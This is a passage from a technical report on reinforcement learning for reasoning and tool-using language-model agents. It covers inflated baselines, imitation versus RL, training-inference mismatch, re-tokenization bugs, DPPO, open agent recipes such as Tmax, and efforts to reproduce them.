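| – with DeepScaleR's RL | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Dr. GRPO model, which had scored 43.3% in its developers' own test, scored 28.0% in the re-evaluation and gained nothing on AIME 2025. Most other RL-trained versions of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero largely kept their gains, including on AIME 2025.

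A low starting score can also make a gain look bigger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular RL papers and found that most had understated how good the model was before training, because of poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings or trouble reading its answers. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the correctly measured starting model. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to about 14. This correction is rough because the test conditions differed. Shao, Li and colleagues, who wrote *Spurious Rewards*, also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the model's score considerably.

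### Imitating a stronger model

Anyone who just wants a reasoning model can skip RL and fine-tune on a stronger model's worked solutions. Two projects in early 2025 did this with very few examples. The s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when the software made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. LIMO reached 57.1% from the same starting model with 817 examples. The OpenThoughts project built much larger data sets, first of 114,000 examples and then of about a million.

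Hochlehnert and colleagues tested smaller models of this kind, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The s1.1 data set has the same questions as s1, but with reasoning generated by R1.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% |
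| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |
| OpenThinker2 | About 1 million | 53.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% |

A thousand examples got the 32-billion-parameter model to 57% but the 7-billion-parameter one only to 19%. The smaller model needed around a million examples to get close. So the claim that a thousand examples are enough applies only to strong starting models. The 72.7% from AM's 1.4 million examples suggests that even those improve with more data.

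A thousand examples of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of DeepSeek-V3-Base's pre-training data. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics. The examples more likely teach it to write at length, check its steps and try again, using mathematics it learned in pre-training. The low price of this training is therefore a little misleading, because Alibaba had already paid for the base model, and Google or DeepSeek for the teacher model. This approach also lets a group produce a respectable reasoning model without knowing how to do RL.

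Imitation and RL also seem to improve models in different ways. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR, which was trained with RL, beat its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem but by only 0.2 points with ten. The gain for s1.1, which was trained by imitation, grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation helps a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, while RL mostly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. However, the comparison covers only two models and 30 problems.

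### What is left of the know-how and base-model views

The evidence from mathematics mostly favours the view that the gain comes from the base model. Ordinary RL adds little to the range of problems a model can solve, a small number of examples works well only on a strong model, and some of Qwen's gains needed no real training signal. Several early replications are also weaker evidence of training know-how than they seemed, since a Qwen model's MATH-500 score can rise even when the reward isn't working.

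The training also matters. The same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 4.3%, 7.3% or 15.7% on AIME 2025 depending on who had trained it, so the difference must come from the data and the training. The best score came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an outside project with published methods. Some groups now have this know-how, though fewer than the number of published successes suggests.

It is less clear that any of this applies to agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of attempts an agent had and the number of rounds in which it could use tools. The RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result in mathematics. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached", but this refers mainly to RL for reasoning.

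*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The chance of failing a task grows with the number of steps, so a model that improves at steps it can already do may begin to complete long tasks that were practically impossible before. In the earlier example of a 30-step task, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time succeeded in only 4% of its attempts, but its pass@256 would be nearly 100%. At 70% per step, it would succeed about twice in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@256 would be 0.6%. If RL raised the agent from 70% to 90% per step, the usual test would count that as a new ability.

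By the same arithmetic, the starting model matters more for agents. If a model succeeds twice in 100,000 attempts, even a group of 64 attempts will almost never include a success, so GRPO gets no training signal. The developer has to find shorter tasks, fine-tune on demonstrations first or start from a better model. This is consistent with the uneven gains that *Tmax* showed across base models.

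## How the method was extended from mathematics to tool use

A model solving a mathematics problem writes the whole attempt itself, while an agent's attempt also includes the output of the commands it issues. The agent reads each result before issuing the next command, so the training software has to run other programs and wait for their output. The reward can still be a 1 or a 0, and the training formula hardly changes. From March 2025 on, outside researchers applied the method to using search engines, then to repairing software, then to general command-line work. Most of their problems came from the systems needed to run the training, not from the formula.

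### One attempt from start to score

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, trained small models to work in a Linux terminal with about as plain a setup as possible. Each task comes with a container, an isolated copy of a Linux system with its own files. Suppose the container holds a web server's log, and the model has to count the failed requests and write the number to a file. (This is a made-up example, but log management is one of their largest task types.) A rollout goes like this:

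1. The model reads the instruction, reasons for a while and writes one command, say to display the first few lines of the log.
2. The harness runs the command in the container and adds the output to the conversation, noting whether the command succeeded.
3. The model reads the conversation so far and writes its next command. Any files it has changed stay changed.
4. The loop continues until the model declares the task done or reaches a limit, which during training was 16 turns or 16,000 tokens.
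5. The harness runs tests that the model has not seen. If the file exists and contains the right number, the attempt scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

Gandhi and colleagues had the model attempt each task 16 times and trained it on the scores with PPO, using DAPO's asymmetric clipping and no KL penalty. A model that counts correctly but writes the number to the wrong file scores 0, the same as one that does nothing.

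### Masking what the tools wrote

The finished rollout is one sequence of tokens, and the model wrote only some of them. If the software applied the formula to every token, a successful attempt would also train the model to produce the text of log files and web pages.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, dealt with this when they trained models to use a search engine while answering factual questions. They give each token an indicator $I_t$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine, and average over the model's own tokens only:

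$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_{t} I_t\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

If an attempt contains 300 tokens of reasoning and queries and 1,500 tokens of retrieved passages, only the 300 count toward the training loss. The model still reads the passages but isn't trained to write them. With retrieved text masked in this way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% across seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% without the mask. *ReSearch* (2025), another search project from the same month, also masks retrieved text.

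### Crediting early steps

Each attempt receives a single score at the end, which GRPO uses to give every token in the attempt the same advantage. If an agent issues 29 sensible commands and then deletes its own work with the 30th, training makes all 30 less likely.

Some RL methods shrink the reward for steps further from the end. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, a framework for training agents inside existing harnesses, write the reward for step $t$ of an attempt with final step $T$ as

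$$r_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, a command issued 30 steps before the end would receive 21% of the final score. Researchers typically set $\gamma$ to 1, so every step receives the full score. This seems sensible because early commands often decide the outcome. For example, an agent that starts by editing the wrong file may never recover. However, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists credit assignment over long tasks, or working out which steps deserve the reward, among the field's unresolved problems.

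### Long, uneven and slightly outdated attempts

One agent may finish in three commands while another spends several minutes installing software. If training waits for the slowest attempt in each batch, expensive chips sit idle, and one attempt that hangs can stop the whole run.

Gandhi and colleagues set a five-minute limit on the environment. Yu, Peng and colleagues also limit elapsed time rather than the number of turns, which they found less dependable because some harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, don't offer a turn limit, and harnesses define a turn in different ways. They discard any attempt that ended in a network failure, a crash or a timeout, because otherwise a model that was doing well when the connection dropped would be penalized.

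Most larger projects also train asynchronously. Some machines keep generating attempts while others update the weights, so the weights may change between generating an attempt and training on it. In *Tmax*, Ivison and colleagues used six servers for generation and two for training, and allowed a lag of up to four steps. Asynchronous training keeps the hardware busy, but the ratio $\rho$ no longer starts at 1. Asynchronous runs therefore can't ignore clipping, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero could because it made a single update from fresh attempts.

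### When two programs disagree about the same model

The ratio can be wrong even with no lag, because the generation and training software do the same arithmetic in different orders and round differently. Khatri and colleagues reduced this training-inference mismatch by using 32-bit numbers.

Differences between the two programs' probabilities affect rare tokens most. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.00010 and the other gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3, which is past DAPO's upper limit of 1.28. The same absolute difference on a token with a probability of 0.9 would leave the ratio almost exactly 1.

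Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much damage this does. They trained R1's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy. With methods that put no limit on the size of updates, the mismatch kept growing until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. At most 0.5% of the updates caused the collapse. They came from failed attempts and cut a token's probability by more than 0.5, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. Blocking only these updates kept the run stable.

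They also found a fault in a common workaround. Many open frameworks recompute the probabilities of finished attempts with the training software and measure each update against the results. Both halves of the ratio then come from the same program, which hides the mismatch between the training and generation software instead of limiting it. Runs that did this collapsed, while training stayed stable when updates were measured against the probabilities that the generation software had recorded. Skipping the recomputation also cuts training costs by about a quarter.

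Agents are more exposed to the problem because their attempts are long. Qi and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much an update improves the model. It contains a penalty of

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{max}^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the attempt in tokens, $D_{max}$ the largest difference between the two distributions at any token, and $\xi$ the largest possible reward. Going from 2,000 tokens to 60,000 multiplies the penalty by about 900. This is a worst case, and they also derive a gentler limit that depends on the average difference.

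### How re-tokenizing text corrupts training

A harness can create a far larger disagreement by saving the conversation as text. Models read and write tokens, and the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. Suppose the vocabulary contains "log", "s" and "logs", and the model writes a folder name as "log" followed by "s". The harness saves the word "logs". The training software later uses a fixed rule to convert that text into the single token "logs".

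| | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote | "log", then "s" | 0.04, then 0.50 |
| What the training software sees | "logs" | 0.90 |

The training software now divides its probability of 0.90 by the recorded 0.04 and gets a ratio of 22.5, although the weights have not changed. If the attempt succeeded, clipping discards the token, which does little harm. If it failed, the formula takes the smaller of the two scores, which is the unclipped one, and pushes down 22.5 times as hard as it should on a token the model never generated. The sequence is also one token shorter than before, so software that matches tokens by position will compare every later token with the probability recorded for a neighbouring token.

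This produces no error message because both token sequences are valid. Instead, the reward curve gets noisier, or the run collapses a few hundred steps later. The fix is to pass the model's original token IDs to the training software and tokenize only the new tool output.

Chat templates, which format the conversation for the model, can cause a related problem. Some delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so the final transcript no longer matches the input the model received when it chose each command. Ivison and colleagues edited Qwen's templates to keep that reasoning, although their stated purpose was better performance. Yu, Peng and colleagues put a small program between the harness and the model that records each prompt with its response, so the training software has the correct pairs even if the harness rearranges the conversation.

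The *Tmax* paper is detailed but doesn't mention re-tokenization. Someone rebuilding the method from the paper would have to know about the problem already or look at the released code.

### Limiting updates by absolute change

Qi and colleagues' solution to the clipping problem is divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO). PPO and GRPO limit the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. DPPO limits the difference between them, or, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) puts it, the absolute shift instead of the relative one. Two of Qi and colleagues' examples show why this matters:

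| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ blocks the first change, which moves less than 1% of the model's probability, but allows the second, which moves 19% and could disrupt something the model had learned well.

DPPO multiplies each token's term in the objective, $\rho_t A_t$, by a mask:

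$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t > 0,\ \rho_t > 1 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } A_t < 0,\ \rho_t < 1 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ideally $D_t$ would measure the change across the whole vocabulary, but storing all those probabilities takes too much memory. The cheap version, binary total variation, looks only at the token that the model chose:

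$$D_t = |\pi_\theta(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|$$

Here $\mu(y_t)$ is the probability recorded when the model generated the token. A fuller version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens did no better. With $\delta = 0.1$, DPPO would let the rare token's probability rise and stop the common token's from falling further.

The mask only blocks changes that move the probability away from its recorded value. It therefore does not protect against the "logs" error in a failed attempt, where the ratio is far above 1 and the change lowers the probability towards the recorded value.

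On mathematics with 8- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores. It also stayed stable in runs where GRPO or CISPO collapsed. The CISPO result is hard to reconcile with that of Khatri and colleagues, who had found CISPO among the best choices. The results may differ because their 32-bit fix had already removed much of the mismatch.

### Recipes for search and software repair

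Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to search using RL alone. Their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% across seven question sets, against 30.4% for the untrained model with search results supplied in its prompt. The same base model trained with RL but without a search engine scored 27.6%. The training questions came from only two of the seven sets, so the model had learned something general about when and how to search. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in long runs. PPO gave the best overall result, but GRPO scored slightly higher in the other three comparisons.

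Software repair required more infrastructure. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 real bugs from Python projects so that each project's tests pass. SWE-Gym, an open collection of 2,438 training tasks of this kind, appeared in December 2024, before R1. Its first author was Jiayi Pan, who later led TinyZero. The team mainly used supervised fine-tuning, with one model to propose fixes and another to choose among them, and reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

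The first big open result from RL alone was *DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of Together AI and Agentica, the group behind DeepScaleR. The two groups trained Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already taught to reason, and released the data, code and logs. DeepSWE solved 42.2% of the faults in one attempt and 71.0% in at least one of 16 attempts. It scored 59% with test-time scaling, in which it made several attempts and one was selected. The developers of SkyRL, an open RL framework, also trained Qwen3-32B with RL, and their SA-SWE-32B reached 39.4%.

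Imitation has generally done better than RL on the same starting model. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six open agents trained from Qwen3-32B, which itself scores 29.1%. The two trained with RL scored 42.2% and 39.4%, while the four trained by imitation scored between 41.9% and 54.0%. DeepSWE also solved fewer command-line tasks than Qwen3-32B (4.9% against 7.5%), so its skill at repair did not transfer to those tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RL, because the imitation agents learned from a stronger teacher model and used 4 to 60 times as many examples.

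### Recipes for the terminal

Gandhi and colleagues published the first of the three main open recipes for command-line agents in January 2026. All three use Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks include system administration, security and scientific computing. After training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of about one task. Their best model, a Qwen3-8B that others had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, went from 1.1% to 6.7%, or from one task to six. They call these gains substantial, though the results more obviously show that a model can improve greatly at simple terminal work and still fail almost everything on a harder test. In 39% of the failures, the model got stuck repeating the same commands.

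Raoof and colleagues' own project, OpenThoughts-Agent, relied mainly on imitation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 attempts by GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and the resulting model reached 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A more capable teacher didn't always help, as training on GPT-5.3-Codex's attempts gave the worst results even though it was the strongest of the teachers they tried on these benchmarks.

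The RL experiments used only an 8-billion-parameter model, and RL helped much more when it followed imitation training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, RL alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 1.5% to 1.9%. Imitation alone raised it to 6.7%, and imitation followed by RL raised it to 13.5%. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, RL alone made the model worse. The choice of training tasks changed the average score by up to 7.6 points, while repeated runs differed by about 2 points.

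| Project | Date | Starting model | Training | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | – | Mainly SFT | SWE-bench Verified | – → 32.0% |
| Search-R1 | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | Seven question sets | 30.4% → 43.1% |
| DeepSWE | July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | RL | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% → 42.2% |
| SA-SWE-32B (SkyRL) | 2025 | Qwen3-32B | RL | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% → 39.4% |
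| Endless Terminals | January 2026 | Qwen3-8B after SFT | RL | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1% → 6.7% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, 32B | June 2026 | Qwen3-32B | SFT | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% → 26.2% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, 8B | June 2026 | Qwen3-8B | SFT, then RL | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.5% → 13.5% |
| Tmax | June 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | RL | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.0% → 33.0% |

### Tmax in detail

Ivison and colleagues published *Tmax* in June 2026 and revised it in November. It is the most complete open account so far of agentic RL on a small model, and most of its parts come from other groups' published work:

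| Setting | Choice | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on updates | DPPO, binary total variation, $\delta = 0.1$ | Qi and colleagues |
| Advantage | Score minus the group's mean | Same rule as Dr. GRPO |
| Averaging of the loss | Over tokens | DAPO |
| Groups with identical scores | Discard and replace | Olmo 3; DAPO did the same |
| Last layer of the model | 32-bit numbers (FP32) | MiniMax |
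| Batch | 8 tasks, 32 attempts at each | Their own tests |
| Length of run | 500 steps | – |

Each attempt could include up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. The 500 steps used 128,000 attempts, not counting those the software discarded. The model typically took 25 to 30 turns per attempt, which amounts to more than three million commands.

The revised paper gives these scores, in percent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a corrected version of the benchmark, and Terminal-Bench Lite is an easier set.

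| Starting model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1 → 18.2 | 1.9 → 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6 → 54.3 | 15.5 → 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 → 65.6 | 20.5 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2 → 77.4 | 43.6 → 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 9.1 → 17.8 | 5.3 → 6.4 |

The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is equivalent to going from 18 tasks to 26 out of the 88 that they could run. With standard errors of under 2 points on each score, it is unlikely to be luck. The 27-billion-parameter model didn't improve measurably. Ivison and colleagues think this is because Qwen3.6 was already so much better than Qwen3.5. (The results on the Lite set are slightly flattering, because they tested each run every 100 steps and reported the version that scored highest on that set.)

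Alibaba had already post-trained all of these starting models, so none is strictly a base model. That probably explains why Ivison and colleagues could skip imitation. When they tried imitation, their data made Qwen3.5-9B worse, though it helped the weaker Qwen3-8B. The recipe therefore shows that outsiders can improve a company's finished small model, which is easier than turning a raw text predictor into an agent. The starting model also matters more than the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B reached 28.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when they trained it on the Endless Terminals tasks, only slightly less than when they used their own tasks.

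**Transfer.** A model trained in one harness might have learned only how to operate that harness. Ivison and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench Lite in three others:

| Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

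At least half of the gain remained after each change. The model also improved on other kinds of task. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. With access to a terminal, its score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. A terminal lets a model calculate, and the trained model had learned to use it for geometry. The untrained model scored 67.5% without a terminal, so most of the improvement came from learning to use the tool well.

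Many of Ivison and colleagues' runs collapsed after about 300 steps. In early trials, DPPO was more stable than GRPO. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 helped, even with the total number of attempts held constant. The 32-bit last layer removed large spikes in the mismatch for Qwen3.5, but Qwen3 had no such spikes, so a team working only with the older model would not have discovered the need for the fix. Ivison and colleagues were most surprised that making the containers more reliable could turn a run that collapsed at 300 steps into one that went smoothly to 1,000.

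### Rewards, data and algorithms for long tasks

*Tmax* shows that one set of choices works, but not which of them matter. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the main choices one at a time in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. Their agents planned trips using six search tools, and a plan succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as the budget, and every common-sense rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 0.1% of the time, so a group of eight attempts had less than a 1% chance of containing a success. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,198 successful plans by a DeepSeek model. That raised the success rate to 19.7% and the chance of a success in each group to 83%, giving GRPO successes to learn from.

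They compared a success-or-failure reward with rewards that gave partial credit. The last column shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven sets of factual questions it had not trained on.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Success or failure | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Credit for each full category of requirements | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
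| Credit for individual requirements as well | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Detailed credit first, success or failure later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

Wu, Sun and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that larger ones do best with detailed credit, and that rewarding only success or failure isn't enough. I would put this more weakly, because with 1,000 test problems each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and rewarding only success or failure gave scores within 3.3 points of those from the best reward at every model size. More strikingly, the last column shows that the reward that produced the best travel planner also lowered its score on other tasks by 5 points, compared with the model before RL.

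Raising the number of training problems from 100 to 1,000 increased the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 37.5% to 49.9%. Doubling the number to 2,000 added less than a point and lowered the score on other tasks from 35.0% to 32.2%. The difficulty of the problems mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 hard problems produced a success rate of 25.9%, compared with 45.3% for easy problems and 49.9% for a mixture. The model seldom solved the hard problems, so it had little to learn from.

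**Algorithm.** DAPO and ARPO, which branches off extra attempts where the model seems unsure, clearly beat GRPO at the smallest size (36.9% and 37.5%, against 30.1%). At 7 billion parameters, GRPO won by more than 4 points, and ARPO used about 50% more computing. The researchers infer that stronger models need less help with exploration. However, they also switched to the more detailed reward at the largest size. That reward gives credit for every requirement, so attempts rarely tie. DAPO replaces groups whose attempts all score the same, so it would have had fewer groups to replace whatever the model's strength.

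They also made tools fail at random during training. The 3-billion-parameter model tolerated failure rates up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and its final performance was noticeably worse. This fits Ivison and colleagues' experience with unreliable containers.

It is still unclear whether RL gives agents new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. Yu, Peng and colleagues' results on everyday office tasks point mostly to dependability. After imitation learning, their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 52.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and RL on 343 training tasks raised that to 55.9%. The share solved in all three attempts rose much more, from 21.7% to 31.7%. The model got better at checking its work and finishing multi-step plans, but remained poor at recovering from errors.

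## Whether published recipes for agents work in other hands

Nearly all the scores for agent recipes come from the recipes' designers, who knew which settings had worked and already had systems that could run hundreds of agents at once. Someone who downloads the code has neither advantage, so their results are a better test of whether the know-how has spread. By late 2026, several groups had tried using recipes that others had published.

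### Six attempts by one group

Wang also keeps a log, *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, of one group's attempts to run six open-source projects. Unusually, it includes the failures.

| Recipe | Model | H100 GPUs | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 15.5% → 51% on held-out tasks | 138 of 2,492 tasks would not build |
| Echo | Qwen3-8B | 8 | Partial: ordinary GRPO went from 25.4% to 30.8%, Echo's own method crashed at step 23 | Fault in the generation software; 6,170 of 8,770 tasks unpublished |
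| Slime's coding-agent example | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64 in the official set-up | Never run | No sandbox service, no training tasks |
| Polar | Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | Abandoned: reward kept rising and falling | Stuck agents, hanging updates, memory crashes, invalid gradients |
| tau-bench (retail) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 73.9% → 79.1% in the first few steps, then paused | About 20 minutes per step, mostly waiting for an outside service |
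| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | Steadily rising curve | Generation ran on past the end of a search query (fixed) |

Endless Terminals was the clearest success. The run took a little over three days, with 550 steps of eight or nine minutes each. The result is close to the rise from 10.7% to 53.3% that Gandhi and colleagues reported for the same model, although Wang's group trained on a third fewer tasks. With 192 held-out tasks, the final score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the gain is too large to be due to chance.

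Search-R1 was easy for a different reason. Its only tool is a document search that runs on the group's own machines, so training needs no outside service and no sandbox (an isolated system in which an agent can safely run commands). Wang gives no final score. The group found a bug in Slime's version of the recipe. The generation software didn't stop when the model finished a search query, and the training software treated the extra text as part of the attempt. The reward rose anyway, so the chart would not have revealed the bug.

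The Echo result is weaker than it looks. Echo also trains the model to predict the terminal's output, which other recipes mask. Only the group's comparison run, which used ordinary GRPO, finished. Its score rose by 5.4 points, but the group tested it on 60 tasks with four attempts at each, so each score has a standard error of at least 2.8 points and the rise is suggestive at best. Echo was 3.7 points ahead at the only checkpoint where the group could compare the two.

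In the tau-bench run, a Gemini model, accessed through an outside service, played a shop's customer. Training took about 4 of the 20 minutes in each step, while the GPUs that generated the agent's replies sat almost idle. The group turned off the simulated customer's reasoning, which cut evaluation time from 5.5 minutes to 2.1 but did not speed up training. The 256 conversations had synchronized, so they all waited for the customer at the same time and then all generated replies at the same time.

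The group never started Slime's example because it had no access to E2B, the sandbox service that the example requires. The obstacle is more the work of setting up the service than any secrecy about it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open post-training recipe, describes how its developers ran the open-source version of E2B on their own machines.

Wang concludes, "The RL idea reproduces; the infrastructure is the hard part." The log supports the first claim, but only on a narrow range of tests. The held-out Endless Terminals tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the group did not run Terminal-Bench, where Gandhi and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model had improved by about one task. All six models were from the Qwen family. The results also come from a single group, which had more H100s than many university labs have.

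The log records no case of an algorithm failing on a working system. But the Polar run can't show whether the algorithm itself works, because the group changed so much else. It used a 4-billion-parameter model instead of the original's 32 billion, and 293 tasks instead of 4,500. It also cut the learning rate to a tenth to cope with invalid gradients, and each update drew on only four tasks. Any of these changes could have made the reward oscillate, even if the software had worked perfectly.

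### How sandbox faults spoil the training signal

Sandbox faults can feed false scores into training without stopping it, which makes them harder to notice than a crash. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the training of a coding model. Early runs often crashed, and adjusting the RL settings did not fix the reward curve. When the developers audited a sample of attempts, they found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In the worst cases, one error left the output of the next 40 or so steps empty. Most of the incorrect results came from bugs in the developers' own framework, and the error rate fell below 1% after they fixed these bugs.

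GRPO is particularly exposed because it compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73. If the sandbox breaks during one of those two and the attempt scores 0, its advantage becomes −0.38, and training pushes the model away from a sound solution. The other correct attempt jumps to +2.65. If 16% of attempts contain a fault, and the faults are independent, then 75% of groups of eight contain at least one. (Not every fault changes the score, so the share of spoiled groups would be lower.)

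Teams handle the remaining faults differently. For an RL run in Raoof and colleagues' *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the software retried failed attempts up to three times and left temporary network and sandbox errors out of the update, but it scored timeouts as 0. Yu, Peng and colleagues discarded timeouts. Scoring timeouts as 0 penalizes a model when the machine is slow, but discarding them removes the penalty for wasting time.

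Slow sandboxes also reduce the amount of training. *Sandman* (2026), which draws on measurements from 122 production runs, explains that asynchronous training can hide the delay, but an agent waiting for a sandbox still occupies one of a limited number of places, so fewer finished attempts reach the trainer. Test scores depend on the sandbox too. Ivison and colleagues found that Daytona, a commercial service, often installed software faster than their own system, so fewer attempts ran out of time. Two groups could therefore get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark solely because they used different sandboxes.

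### From a private system to public software

Mercor, a company that sells training tasks written by professionals, trained two open-weight models on a private RL system in early 2026. In September, it and the developers of the open framework SkyRL published a guide to doing the same with public software. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's score rose from 16.11% to 27.29% on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law, each set in a simulated company with its own documents, email and chat. The starting models differed from the earlier ones, so this is more a transfer of the method than an exact replication.

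Most of the guide is about the work before the main run. The team first ran the untrained model on its tasks and read the transcripts to see which failures the model had caused. Many came from its tools and software setup instead. The PowerPoint tool returned an empty result for every call, even when it had worked. The PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some Python packages were missing. The team repaired these faults, cut over-long tool results, and let the model retry after a malformed tool call. The average reward of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training.

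The team estimates that one pass through the training tasks with the faulty harness would have produced about the same gain. A group that skipped the repairs could therefore have published a respectable RL result even though its model had mainly learned to avoid a broken PowerPoint tool.

The team next trained the model on only 32 tasks to see whether it could memorize them. It did poorly on tasks that the checker graded by comparing files before and after the attempt. The checker was extracting the changes incorrectly, and the model could learn these tasks once the team replaced that part of the checker. A trial like this takes little compute and would probably have exposed several of the faults in Wang's log before a long run.

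The team then tested individual choices on the 35-billion-parameter model, averaging three passes over the benchmark and treating differences of about a point as ties:

| Choice | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Give each task equal weight in the loss | +3.9 points |
| Warn the model when 20% of its context is left | +3.0 points |
| DPPO instead of the loss used for GLM-5 | Within noise |
| Leave over-long attempts out of the update | −1.5 points |
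| Penalize length | None, or slightly negative |

(The guide cites the same pair of runs for the first two effects, so at least one of those labels must be wrong.)

The first result concerns how the loss is averaged. Attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, so pooling all the tokens in a batch gives the longest attempt 64 times the weight of the shortest. DAPO's published formula avoids this by averaging within each task's group. According to the guide, most open frameworks pool the whole batch instead, so people who thought they were using DAPO's formula often were not using it.

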